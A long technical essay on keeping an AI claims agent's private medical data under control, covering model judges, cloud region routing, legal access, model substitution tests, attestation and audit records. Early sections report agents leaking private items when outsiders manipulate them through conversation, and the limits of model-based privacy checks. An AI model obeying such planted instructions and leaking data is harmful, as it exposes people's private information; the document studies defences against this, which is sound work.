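A version of *MNC* keeps a running total of the estimated risk from successive messages and stops when the total reaches a limit. This reduced the attacker's advantage only slightly, from 3.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but considerably lowered the share of tasks completed, from 56.7% to 47.3%.

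### Should the model have a say?

Shim and colleagues argue that restrictions have to be enforced outside the model, because an outsider who can write to the agent can influence any judgement it makes from the conversation. They tested a detailed prompt that told the agent to verify identities and ask for consent before sharing anything. Under the attacks the prompt was developed to resist, the agent leaked at most 3% of private items. It leaked 52.2% when asked to fill in its part of a shared document, and 75.6% when asked to delete the false entries from a list about someone's health, because the remaining entries were the true ones. FlowSeal cut the last two rates to 0.5% and 2.3%.

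Redpanda's results support the same view. Written privacy rules reduced exact disclosures in final answers from 27.5% to 3.7% of trials, but protected data still entered the agent's context in 52.1% of trials, down from 55.1%. The rules changed what the agents told the user much more than what they read. This gives the insurer little protection, because the claims agent writes its delegation messages from its context.

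Better models weaken the argument somewhat. Shim and colleagues ran most of their tests on DeepSeek-V3.2, and cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol followed hidden instructions a sixth as often as a model from four months earlier. But a lower failure rate is not a guarantee, and Guo and colleagues' tests, described earlier, still found leaks by Claude Opus 5 in about a third of tasks.

The better argument for involving models is that labels are a poor way to decide whether a disclosure is appropriate. According to the theory of *contextual integrity*, that depends on who sends the information, who receives it and what people expect in that setting. A psychiatrist may tell a patient's GP about a depressive episode but not the patient's employer. An administrator would struggle to write a rule for every such case.

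Palumbo and colleagues give an example in which a manager's agent asks an employee's personal agent when the employee is free. The personal agent's first draft mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with his parents and stress over a failed pitch. A model acting as judge rejects the draft for giving reasons, and the personal agent rewrites it, without access to the original records, until only the times are left. A label on the calendar could have blocked or allowed the reply, but could not have produced the useful version with only the times. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the judge might miss a cleverly worded reason.

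Even FlowSeal, which uses software to make sure its check takes place, depends on a model's judgement. When Shim and colleagues replaced the checking model with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, leaks stayed low at 1.3%, but the agents completed none of the harmless tasks, partly because nobody in the test answered requests for permission. When they let every message through, 24.9% of private items leaked.

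So Shim and colleagues are right about enforcement, but a model can still advise on exceptions if software limits what its advice can release. *SafeFlow* (2026) lets a model point to evidence about a message but not authorise its release. APPA lets a model approve exceptions within limits that a person has set. The insurer could use a judge in this way for remarks to the fraud supplier, which already has a contract. The harness would still keep medical reports from the cheaper model, whatever the judge concluded. If the judge made a mistake, the supplier might learn something it didn't need to know, but no new company would receive the data.

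## Does choosing a region keep the data there?

The harness can keep Jana Weber's hospital report in the EU only if the insurer's list of EU recipients is accurate. To draw up that list, the insurer has to find out what choosing a *region* covers at each provider. A region is a group of data centres in one area, such as Frankfurt or London. Choosing one usually fixes where the provider stores a customer's files, but often not where the model runs, and the model can only process the report in readable form.

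### A request through Amazon Bedrock

Suppose the claims agent runs on a server in Frankfurt and requests a medical summary through Amazon Bedrock. The harness sends the request to Bedrock's Frankfurt address. What happens next depends on the model identifier in the request, according to AWS's *Regional availability by models*:

- If the identifier has no prefix, Bedrock processes the request in Frankfurt and nowhere else. AWS calls this the in-region option.
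- If it starts with `eu.`, Bedrock sends the request to a region within the EU, and the answer comes back to Frankfurt. This is geographic routing.
- If it starts with `global.`, Bedrock can use any commercial region in the world that supports the model.

Global routing costs less than geographic routing for some models, so developers have a reason to choose it.

AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Europe* explains that EU routing never sends a request from Frankfurt to London or Zurich, which are outside the EU. When AWS creates a geographic profile for a model, it permanently fixes the list of destination regions. The list for global routing grows as AWS opens new regions, so an insurer that accepts global routing today also accepts any countries AWS adds later.

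All three options use the same Frankfurt address, so a firewall that checks addresses can't tell them apart. A gateway can refuse any identifier that doesn't start with `eu.`.

AWS doesn't offer every option for every model. For Claude, a customer in Frankfurt or London can choose from these:

| Model | Frankfurt only | London only | EU routing from Frankfurt | Global routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
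| Opus 5.5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Haiku 5.5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 | No | No | No | Yes |

The insurer permits Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so it can keep processing in the EU but can't promise customers that the processing will stay in Germany. If a developer wanted to move the summarising subagent to Fable 5.1 for better quality, they would have to use global routing from Frankfurt, which would also change which countries might receive the report.

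Some customers need a stricter limit than a whole continent. AWS's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes an American company that required Bedrock to process its engineers' requests in London, not just accept them there. AWS first tried Mantle, its newer interface to Bedrock, but went back to the older one after running into a limitation. The availability table fits this account, since it shows that only the older interface can confine Opus 5.5 to London. A customer can enforce this kind of limit with an access policy that refuses requests to other regions, and can check AWS's audit log, which records the region that processed a rerouted request.

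A London-only rule also restricts fallback to other models. When Claude Code's safety checks flag a request to Opus 5.5, they move it to Opus 5 or Opus 4.8, and AWS doesn't offer either one in London alone. The company would have to let flagged requests either fail or leave London.

### Defaults at other providers

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, has similar options. *The Inference Region Your Data Residency Policy Forgot to Pin*, on the engineering blog tianpan.co, summarises them. Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, describes its own options in *Cross-region inference*.

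| Provider | Narrowest option | Middle option | Widest option | Where the customer makes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | One region | A geography, such as the EU | Any commercial region | In each request |
| Azure | One region | A data zone covering several countries | Any Azure region | When setting up a model |
| Snowflake | The account's home region | Chosen clouds or geographies | Any supported region on any cloud | In one setting for the whole account |

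An agent that can name its own model on Bedrock may therefore be able to change the routing too. On Snowflake only an account administrator can change it, which is safer, but organisations that joined after 9 March 2026 have the widest routing option by default. Most older accounts keep requests on the same cloud and in the same geography.

Snowflake keeps the customer's stored data in the home region. The prompt and answer travel to the processing region, but Snowflake doesn't keep them there. If the request moves between cloud companies, it crosses the public internet encrypted. Snowflake bills the home region wherever the processing happens, so the insurer couldn't tell from its invoice where a medical report had gone.

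Azure also keeps stored data in the customer's chosen geography under all three options. According to tianpan.co, most teams choose global processing because it is the default and has the highest quota. Anthropic's own API offers US or global processing but no EU-only option, according to the same blog. A German insurer that wants Claude to run only in the EU would have to buy it through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google.

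UiPath's *Test Cloud admin guide* says that the company, which sells software for automating office work, "temporarily" sends data to another region when the customer's region doesn't have the chosen model. Each transfer lasts only until the model answers, but it happens on every request until the model becomes available locally. In June 2026, UiPath processed European customers' requests to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 in the EU but sent requests to GPT-5.2 to the United States, so changing model versions could change where a customer's data was processed.

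The destination can also change between testing and live use. UiPath kept an Australian customer's Sonnet 4.5 requests in Australia while a developer tested an agent in the design tool, but sent them to the United States when the finished agent ran. However, UiPath does not offer globally hosted models to customers for whom it enforces strict data residency.

### When the region is full

When a region runs out of computing capacity or goes offline, the provider can return an error or process the request elsewhere. If it processes the request elsewhere, the customer still gets an answer and may never notice that the data left the region. An article on tianpan.co describes an audit that found about 4% of European prompts had gone to the United States during a 40-minute capacity shortage. The article names no company or source, so the story only illustrates the problem.

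If a model that normally runs in the customer's region fails, UiPath returns an error and tells the customer to try again, rather than sending the data to another region. The data does leave the region when the model isn't offered there.

The insurer's own software can break the rule even if the provider follows it. Anthropic's gateway and Claude Code can both reroute a failed request. Suppose the first request uses EU routing and the backup uses global routing. The hospital report stays in the EU until the EU regions are busy, and then it can go anywhere. To prevent this, a checkpoint has to inspect retries as well as first attempts.

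For the claims agent, the insurer could allow only model identifiers that start with `eu.`, including in every fallback list. If all the allowed models fail, the harness should wait, try again and then pass the claim to an assessor. Most hospital bills can wait an hour, but some customers will need approval for an operation that night, so the insurer would need either a second provider in the EU or an assessor on call.

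AWS's *Data retention* explains that Bedrock already blocks a request if the model requires AWS to keep data and the customer's settings don't allow it. If an insurer chooses zero retention and a subagent sends a medical report to such a model, the request fails instead of leaving an unexpected copy of the report with AWS.

### Copies and people with access

Even if the model always runs in the EU, other parts of the service may hold the report or let people open it elsewhere. The insurer needs an answer about each one:

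| Part of the service | Question for the provider |
|---|---|
| Storage | Which countries hold files and conversation history? |
| Processing | Which regions may run the model, including during an outage? |
| Caches | Where does the provider keep parts of prompts for reuse? |
| Logs | Do logs contain full prompts, and where are they? |
| Abuse monitoring | Who keeps or reviews prompts, for how long, and where? |
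| Support access | From which countries can staff open customers' data? |

Providers use caches to avoid processing the same long instructions again. According to tianpan.co, a request that stays in its region may still draw on a global cache, but the site gives no example of a provider that allows this. The insurer is partly responsible for logs. If it sends full prompts to a monitoring service in Virginia, it also sends the medical reports in them.

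Abuse monitoring can differ between versions of a model. For Fable 5, AWS announced in June 2026 that Anthropic would require all traffic to be retained for 30 days, and that the data would leave AWS's security boundary. For Fable 5.1, AWS keeps the prompts and answers itself for up to 30 days, and Amazon's staff may review them. This means one fewer company holds the data, but the insurer would still have to ask which country AWS keeps it in.

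A change in these settings is also easy to miss. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS's audit log lists requests through Mantle under a different source name from ordinary Bedrock requests. A security tool that checks only for the older name won't detect it if someone switches on data sharing for a project.

Support staff abroad may be able to read data without moving any files. Microsoft lets some staff reach systems in its European data centres through virtual desktops, which show the screen of a machine running elsewhere. It forbids bulk transfers out of Europe and limits which addresses those staff can visit. This makes a large leak less likely, but an engineer abroad may still see a customer's document.

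### The TikTok decision

Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025 over European users' data that employees in China could access remotely. TikTok had stored the data mainly in the United States and Singapore. The regulator treated the remote access as a transfer to China and found that TikTok had failed to show that the data received protection equivalent to the EU's. In its own assessment, TikTok had identified Chinese laws, including those on counter-terrorism and espionage, that differed materially from European standards.

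That finding accounted for €485 million. The other €45 million was for an earlier privacy policy that didn't name China or explain the remote access. TikTok replied that the Chinese authorities had never asked it for European users' data and that it had never given them any. The regulator didn't need to prove that TikTok had handed over data, because the law required the company to verify the protection before allowing the access.

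TikTok had also told the regulator throughout the investigation that it didn't store European users' data in China. In April 2025 it corrected this, saying it had discovered two months earlier that a limited amount had been on servers there and had since deleted it. The regulator based the fine on the remote access, and opened a second investigation into the storage in July 2025.

The decision also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers unless they complied with EU law within six months. TikTok appealed, and the Irish High Court allowed the transfers to continue while the appeal was pending.

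The correction is worrying for anyone who relies on a supplier's statement about location, because TikTok took years to establish the facts about its own servers. The insurer's fraud supplier may honestly say that it keeps claims in Frankfurt and still be wrong. The insurer should ask how the supplier checks where claims are stored, and also who can open them from abroad.

### Claude in Microsoft Copilot

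Microsoft has changed where Claude runs for Microsoft 365 Copilot, along with some of the defaults. When it switched Claude on for most of the product's business users in January 2026, it left Claude off by default in Europe and excluded it from the *EU Data Boundary*, Microsoft's commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland).

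Microsoft was less cautious with a separate setting for Excel and PowerPoint. It turned the setting on by default for European organisations that opened their accounts after 25 March 2026, although the processing took place outside the boundary. An insurer that signed up in April and left the settings alone could have had a spreadsheet of claims processed outside the EU.

On 5 November, Microsoft promised to move Claude's processing in Copilot inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of 2026 (Lamanna, 2026, *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*). The announcement described Claude as off by default in Europe, but *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (Topedia Blog, 2026) reports that on 9 December Microsoft will switch it on for European organisations that have never changed the setting.

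Microsoft will start the move in December and has promised to finish it by the end of the year, so Claude could be on in some accounts before its processing has moved. Administrators who can't accept that can avoid it by switching Claude off now and waiting for Microsoft to confirm the move.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that British customers will get Claude by default on the same day, but Anthropic will process their data in the United States. If the German insurer had a British subsidiary with its own account, the two offices could use the same assistant with its default settings and have their documents processed on different continents.

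Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stay off in Copilot unless an administrator allows them. Topedia Blog quotes Microsoft's warning that Anthropic stores the data from these models and that Microsoft's customer agreement doesn't cover that data. Choosing either model would change both where the data is stored and which contract protects it.

Microsoft's promise also covers Copilot only. InfoQ (2026) reported that developers who bought Claude through Microsoft Foundry had no European data zone in July 2026. Content that automatic safeguards flagged could leave Azure for review by Anthropic, even if the customer had chosen Azure hosting for Claude. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who works with a large Dutch bank and says the bank forbids Claude through Foundry for this reason. One anonymous comment can't show how common such bans are, but a bank with strict residency rules would have had good reason to impose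 one.

### Agents on the customer's own machines

An organisation can also try to avoid the question by running the agent itself. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, from May 2026, describes letting customers run an agent's tools on their own machines so that sensitive files stay "within your enterprise perimeter". Anthropic still keeps each session's history on its servers in that version, but not in the self-hosted version from November.

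The model still runs outside the customer's infrastructure. Vonk, who compared Anthropic's announcement with its documentation, points out that every prompt and tool result still goes to the model's provider. When the claims agent opens the hospital report, the file stays on the insurer's disk, but the agent sends its text to the provider with the next request. An egress allowlist can't prevent this because it has to include the model's address.

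If Anthropic is the provider, each request also carries identifiers for the session, the agent and its environment, and the customer can't turn them off. They contain no names or medical details, but they reveal when the customer's server created them. Vonk worked from the documentation and didn't run the software. The insurer could observe the traffic at its own gateway before using the software for real claims.

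Since 2 December 2026, customers have also been able to run Claude in their own data centres, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). The customer supplies the building and power, and AWS installs and manages the equipment. Amazon says that neither its operators nor the model's developer can see the prompts. This gives customers far more certainty about where processing happens than a region setting does, but it suits a national bank or an oil company better than a small insurer. An American company would also still manage the equipment.

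### American orders for data in Europe

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid order, even if they store it abroad. An American court can therefore order Amazon or Microsoft to hand over a medical report stored on a server the company controls in Frankfurt. The Act can also apply to a European company that does enough business in the United States.

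Under the Act, investigators generally need a judge's warrant to obtain the content of messages or files, and the provider can challenge the order. People sometimes say the Act gives the American government open access to European data, but that is an exaggeration. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order doesn't by itself justify a transfer unless an international agreement supports it. A provider could therefore face both an American order to disclose a report and a European duty to withhold it.

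At a French Senate inquiry in June 2025, a senator asked Microsoft France to guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without French approval. Anton Carniaux, its director of public and legal affairs, said he could not. He added that such a disclosure had never happened and that Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded. A customer can therefore reasonably judge the risk to be low, but cannot rule it out.

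Encryption with the insurer's own key helps protect stored files, but an ordinary model needs unencrypted text, so the host holds the text in readable form while the model runs. Hardware that hides its memory from the host could reduce this exposure. If AWS's staff can't read what runs in a customer's data centre, Amazon may have little to hand over. It is uncertain whether a court would agree that Amazon lacks control over equipment it manages.

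The insurer could protect the data more completely by running an open-weight model on its own machines or with a European host that has no American parent or business, but it would have to accept whatever that model does less well. For routine hospital claims, a mistaken fallback or a careless default seems more likely to expose data than an American warrant, so I would fix those first. A government ministry with diplomatic files might reasonably address the risk of a warrant first.

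### Checking location by delay

A customer can test a claim about location by measuring how long an answer takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and a message has to go out and come back. If *T* is the round trip in milliseconds, the machine that replied can be at most

*d* = 200 × *T* / 2 km

away. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds therefore comes from within 1,000 km. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables don't run straight and equipment along the route adds delay.

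Computing time makes the distance limit less useful. If the machine spent 4 of those 10 milliseconds computing, it was at most 600 km away, but a customer who can't verify those 4 milliseconds can conclude only that it was within 1,000 km. A language model often needs several hundred milliseconds to produce its first word. Two points on Earth are at most about 20,000 km apart, so a delay of 200 milliseconds or more doesn't rule out any location.

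The insurer could measure something quicker, such as the time it takes to open a connection. This only helps locate the machine that accepts the connection, which may not be the one that runs the model. Virginia is about 6,500 km from Frankfurt, so a reply that reaches Frankfurt within 65 milliseconds can't have come from Virginia. But on Bedrock, the insurer connects to Frankfurt even when global routing sends the report to another continent, so a fast connection could wrongly suggest that the report stayed in Europe.

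The test works better if the machine that runs the model signs a short, unpredictable message with a key that no other machine holds, because a nearby relay then can't answer for it. Even so, a 10-millisecond reply measured from Frankfurt wouldn't prove that the machine was in the EU, since London and Zurich are also within 1,000 km. Measuring from several cities could narrow the area.

A slow reply doesn't prove where a machine is, since any machine can wait before it answers. A fast reply shows where the machine with the key is, but that machine could reply from Frankfurt in two milliseconds and still send a copy of Jana Weber's report to Singapore a second later.

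## How can anyone check afterwards which model did the work?

Measuring delays can help locate a machine, but it can't identify the model running there. Suppose Jana Weber complains months later that the insurer refused part of her claim, and an assessor finds that the summary of her hospital report left out a complication. An investigator has to find out which model wrote the summary, on whose machines and from which pages. Other summaries may contain the same mistake if a vetted model wrote this one, while finding that an unvetted model wrote it would show that the insurer's allowlist had failed.

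### What a model's name leaves out

The investigator might start with the subagent's definition, which gives the model as `haiku`. In November 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Code translated its aliases like this:

| Alias | Anthropic's own API | Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `opus` | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.6 |
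| `sonnet` | Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| `haiku` | Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |

Older versions of Claude Code map the same aliases to older models, so the investigator also needs to know which provider and which version of Claude Code the insurer was using that day.

Interrupted work makes this harder. If someone starts a session with the alias `haiku` on Haiku 4.5 and resumes it after the alias has moved to Haiku 5.5, the session continues on the newer model. On Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry, Claude Code chooses a model from the current settings instead of restoring the earlier one. Two models may have worked on one claim, so the insurer should record the model for each request.

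Claude Code warns users when it replaces a requested model with a newer version, but leaves the warning out of the structured output formats that an unattended agent is likely to use. Anthropic instead tells customers to read the result's `modelUsage` field, which names the model that ran. The insurer should save that field with every claim.

### Composer 2 and its unnamed base

Even an exact version name may not reveal who developed a model. Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 as its own coding model. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the launch materials did not mention that Composer 2 had started as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A user noticed an identifier in the service's responses that pointed to Kimi, and others pressed Cursor to explain. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its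 new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's staff with the discovery.

Moonshot confirmed the connection on 20 March in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), which explained that Cursor used Kimi through the American company Fireworks AI under an authorised partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Another employee said that only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model went into the base. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) does name Kimi K2.5, and describes how Cursor trained it further, first on a large collection of mostly code and then to work as an agent. The later Composer 2.5 has the same base, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

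A company that had banned Chinese-developed models could have approved Composer 2 without knowing that it was breaking its own rule. Some customers who hadn't chosen Composer still had subagents running on it because of Cursor's defaults. This doesn't show that customers' code went to China, since Moonshot's statement describes Fireworks as the host. The discovery depended on a string of text that Cursor could have removed, so failing to find such a string in another product is weak evidence that its vendor trained the model from scratch.

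### What the House investigation found

The Composer case became an example in a congressional investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere. The Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results on 20 November 2026 (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). Their first finding is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but "much of that use is hard to track". According to the foreword, on the House Homeland Security Committee's site, someone can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

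A company can also download a model without any commercial relationship with its developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which draws on about the first 20 pages of the 50-page House report. An auditor may therefore find no contract or invoice. DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and made real use of 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 to run.

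A model could read a lot of data without reaching that threshold. At Composer 2's launch price of $0.50 per million input tokens, $5,000 pays for 10 billion tokens, which is two million extracts from hospital reports if each is 5,000 tokens long. An insurer that counted only models above such a threshold could miss a cheap subagent that reads every claim.

The report groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". Its 12 recommendations include a standard for documenting where models come from and an *AI bill of materials*, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Both fit that heading. A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. Under a proposed June amendment on the site of the House Rules Committee (2026), such a list for defence systems would cover training data, who changed each component and why,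 and how the organisation approves changes.

A good bill of materials would have listed Kimi K2.5 as a component of Composer 2. It wouldn't identify the model that summarised Jana Weber's report, because it describes a product, not each request. The same limit applies to a plan the Trump administration was considering in November to make companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Companies could also disclose only the use they knew about. An agent choosing from a reseller's catalogue may well pick a Chinese model, since the three most-used models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* (2026).

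### The provider's own records

The easiest evidence to get for a single request is the provider's record of it, which usually gives the time, the model and the number of tokens. The record is good for catching the insurer's own mistakes, such as a forgotten default or an alias that changed meaning, because an honest provider has no reason to hide those. But it is the provider's own account, so it can't be used to catch a provider that bills for one model and runs another.

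The insurer can learn more by comparing records from different systems. Suppose the harness logged 1,200 requests on one day and the provider billed for 1,260. The harness didn't log the other 60, which may have come from automatic retries, a safety check or a script using the insurer's key. An auditor should compare the number of requests for each model as well as the totals, because swapping one of the provider's models for another leaves the total unchanged.

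This comparison can't reveal a delegate that is missing from both records. Cursor didn't bill some enterprise customers for its built-in subagents, so those customers couldn't have found the subagents from an invoice. When a reseller sits between the insurer and the host, the reseller's record may also only repeat what the host told it.

### Testing the answers

A customer who doesn't trust the provider can test the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies providers that secretly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one, such as a smaller model or a compressed copy of the original. Asking the model for its name is unreliable. When the researchers added a hidden instruction telling models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models identified themselves correctly much less often.

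It works better to send the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the two sets of answers. In one such test, *k* is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. If *x* and *x′* are answers from the trusted copy, and *y* and *y′* are answers from the provider, the distance between the two sets is

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

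where E means the average over many pairs. If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, the distance should be close to zero. To judge whether a measured distance is large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart.

A provider can weaken this test by substituting only some of the answers. If it uses another model for a share *s* of requests, the distance given by the formula is *s*² times the distance for full substitution. At 20%, only 4% of the distance is left. Cai and colleagues found the same weakness in practice when a compressed copy of a large Llama model wrote 20% of the answers. The test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate it was set to have for an honest provider.

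Trained classifiers can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but in Cai and colleagues' tests they did no better than chance at telling a model from its compressed copy. The insurer would probably mind a compressed copy less than a different model, although the copy could still make more mistakes on medical reports than the original.

Newer tests do better, though on different substitutions, so their results don't measure progress since 2025:

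| Test | Share of answers substituted | How often it detects this | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, on a compressed large Llama model | 20% | About 5% | About 5% |
| *Contagious Fingerprints*, after eight turns | 25% | 35–36% | 1–11% |
| *Contagious Fingerprints*, after eight turns | 50% | 78–79% | 1–11% |
| *Contagious Fingerprints*, after eight turns | 100% | 100% | 1–11% |
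| *API-TAIL* | 10% | Detects it with a few hundred requests | Within its limit on all 26 ordinary honest services |

*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) examines conversations that a substitute model takes over partway through, and shows that what the test detects depends on the score used. Its classifier-based scores respond mainly to a change of model. Another score, which measures how likely the claimed model was to write each answer, raised an alarm in every session where an honest provider had only changed the *temperature*, the setting for how much a model's wording varies.

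Honest providers differ in other ways too. Cai and colleagues set two models to choose the most likely word every time and sent 100 prompts to several providers, but the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to allow for such differences. It costs cents in API charges and takes a few minutes of computing. The test raised no false alarms on 26 honest services, which is encouraging, but that sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate as high as 11%.

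Mei and colleagues score answers on the auditor's own machine, which requires a copy of the model. The insurer can't get a copy of Claude, so it would have to compare its provider with another service it trusts. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) takes this approach with 16 models, including some from the Claude and GPT families. It counts a flagged honest service as a false positive only if the service uses the same configuration as the reference, so the false positive rate for honest services in general could be higher. If the trusted service is Anthropic's own API, the comparison can expose a dishonest reseller but not a substitution by Anthropic.

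As with DLP, false alarms add up over repeated checks. An insurer that tested an honest provider every week for a year would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm if the false positive rate were 5%, and a 41% chance if it were 1%. A single alarm therefore justifies testing again with new prompts but doesn't justify cancelling a contract.

A dishonest provider may also recognise a test and answer it with the right model. The insurer can make this harder by using prompts that resemble its ordinary work, such as requests to summarise invented hospital reports. The right model could still do less work than the insurer paid for. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) addresses this problem with an audit of reasoning effort.

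These tests are hard to apply to Weber's complaint mainly because they need many answers. They can show that a provider probably used a different model for a tenth of its answers last month, but not whether it did so for her summary.

### What attestation proves

Hardware can provide evidence about a single request. An *attestation* is a signed statement from hardware about which software is running on it. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a processor that protects its contents from the rest of the machine. A check could work like this:

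1. The host loads the software and the model's weights into the protected environment, and the system computes a hash of both.
2. The insurer sends a random number, so that the host can't reuse an old statement.
3. The hardware signs the hash, the random number and a new encryption key whose private half never leaves the protected environment.
4. The insurer verifies the signature using the chipmaker's certificate and compares the hash with the one it expects.
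5. The insurer encrypts the hospital report with the new key, so only the software it has just checked can read it.

Without the last step, a provider could pass the check on one machine and send the report to another.

Anyone can compute the expected hash for an open-weight model. For Claude, Anthropic would have to publish a hash, and the insurer would have to trust that it belonged to the right model. The hash would still let the insurer check that the model hadn't changed since the insurer tested it. It wouldn't show which model that one was built from, so an attestation for Composer 2 would have been correct without mentioning Kimi. Cai and colleagues add that customers need to be able to inspect the software around the model, or they can't tell what the hash of that software represents.

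Protection slows the model only slightly. In Cai and colleagues' test of a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip, it increased the wait for the first token from 65 to 71 milliseconds and, with 64 simultaneous requests, reduced total output by less than 3%. Cai and colleagues consider adoption the main barrier, because providers have to buy suitable hardware and agree to offer the check.

Someone with physical access to the machine can forge an attestation. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption always produced the same output for the same data at the same address, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret signing keys. With those keys, they could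 forge attestations from Intel's protected environments and make work on an Nvidia chip appear protected when it wasn't. Chipmakers generally say they don't promise that their products will stop attacks of this kind.

This is a serious weakness because the company that the customer wants to check is often the host, which has physical access to the machines. Attestation is more convincing from a reseller that rents servers from a large cloud company, and so can't open them, than from an unknown company that runs cheap machines of its own. A stolen key would also defeat the location test that relies on a key no other machine holds.

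### A record that follows the claim

Even perfect evidence about a model call is of limited use unless someone can connect it to Weber's claim. The harness can make that connection by giving each task an identifier and attaching it to every delegation made for that task. Each record should also identify the request that led to it, so an investigator can trace a delegate back to the agent that started it. Web engineers already trace requests between services this way, and a standard called Trace Context defines how to pass the identifiers between them.

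Here is a record that the insurer might keep for the medical summary, with invented details:

| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Task | T-90317 | Harness |
| This request, and the one that led to it | 3, from 1 | Harness |
| Delegating agent | Claims agent, configuration 14 | Harness |
| Delegate | Medical summary subagent | Harness |
| Time | 17 November, 10:42:07 to 10:42:31 | Harness |
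| Model requested | Haiku 5.5, full version name | Harness |
| Model that answered | Haiku 5.5, full version name | Provider's response |
| Provider and host | Amazon Bedrock, on Amazon's machines | Catalogue of approved services |
| Region | Sent to Frankfurt, processed in Paris | AWS's audit log |
| Data sent | Pages 2 to 5 of the hospital report, labelled "health, EU, approved models only" | Harness |
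| Hashes of the message and the summary | Two codes | Harness |
| Signature | Code covering all the fields above | Log server |

The record has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered because the harness or the provider may substitute a different model. The task identifier is random because the outside fraud supplier will also receive it and does not need Weber's policy number.

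With this record, the investigator can narrow down why the complication was missed. If it was on page 6, the subagent never received it, and the insurer should correct the way it prepares extracts. If it was on page 4 but not in the summary, the subagent left it out. If it was in the summary, the claims agent or the assessor overlooked it. The investigator needs the stored text for these checks, and can use the hashes to confirm that nobody has changed it.

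The log contains hashes so that it doesn't become another full copy of the medical report. An ordinary hash would be risky for a short form, because someone who saw the log could hash every likely answer and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this. The record is still personal data as long as the insurer can link it to Weber, so the insurer has to protect it and eventually delete it.

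A signature proves that the key holder approved the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the entries are true. If Bedrock wrongly reported Haiku 5.5, the insurer would be signing a record that contained the error. A signature from the provider would be better, because the provider couldn't later deny what it had reported. The log server should run where the agent can't write to it, and each record should include the previous record's hash so that a missing record can be detected.

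### Where the chain breaks

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents by who governs them. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations follow agreed rules, but none can control the whole system. In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between agents that "no single organisation's controls can reach".

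How complete the insurer's records are depends on who governs each task. The insurer alone governs the medical summary and the billing script, so it can require a complete record of each. The fraud check is federated if the insurer and its supplier have agreed on rules, but even then the insurer's own log ends with "sent to supplier's agent". If the supplier's agent passes the claim to another model and that model wrongly flags Weber as a fraud risk, the insurer can't tell from its own records which model made the mistake. If an agent found a fraud checker on the open internet, the insurer might have only a web address.

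The insurer can extend the chain by contract. It could send its task identifier with each claim and require the supplier to return a signed record of the model, host and region used, including those used by any further delegates. The supplier would have to require the same from its own suppliers, and the chain would end at any supplier that refused. The Agent2Agent protocol doesn't require any of this information, so both companies would have to add it.

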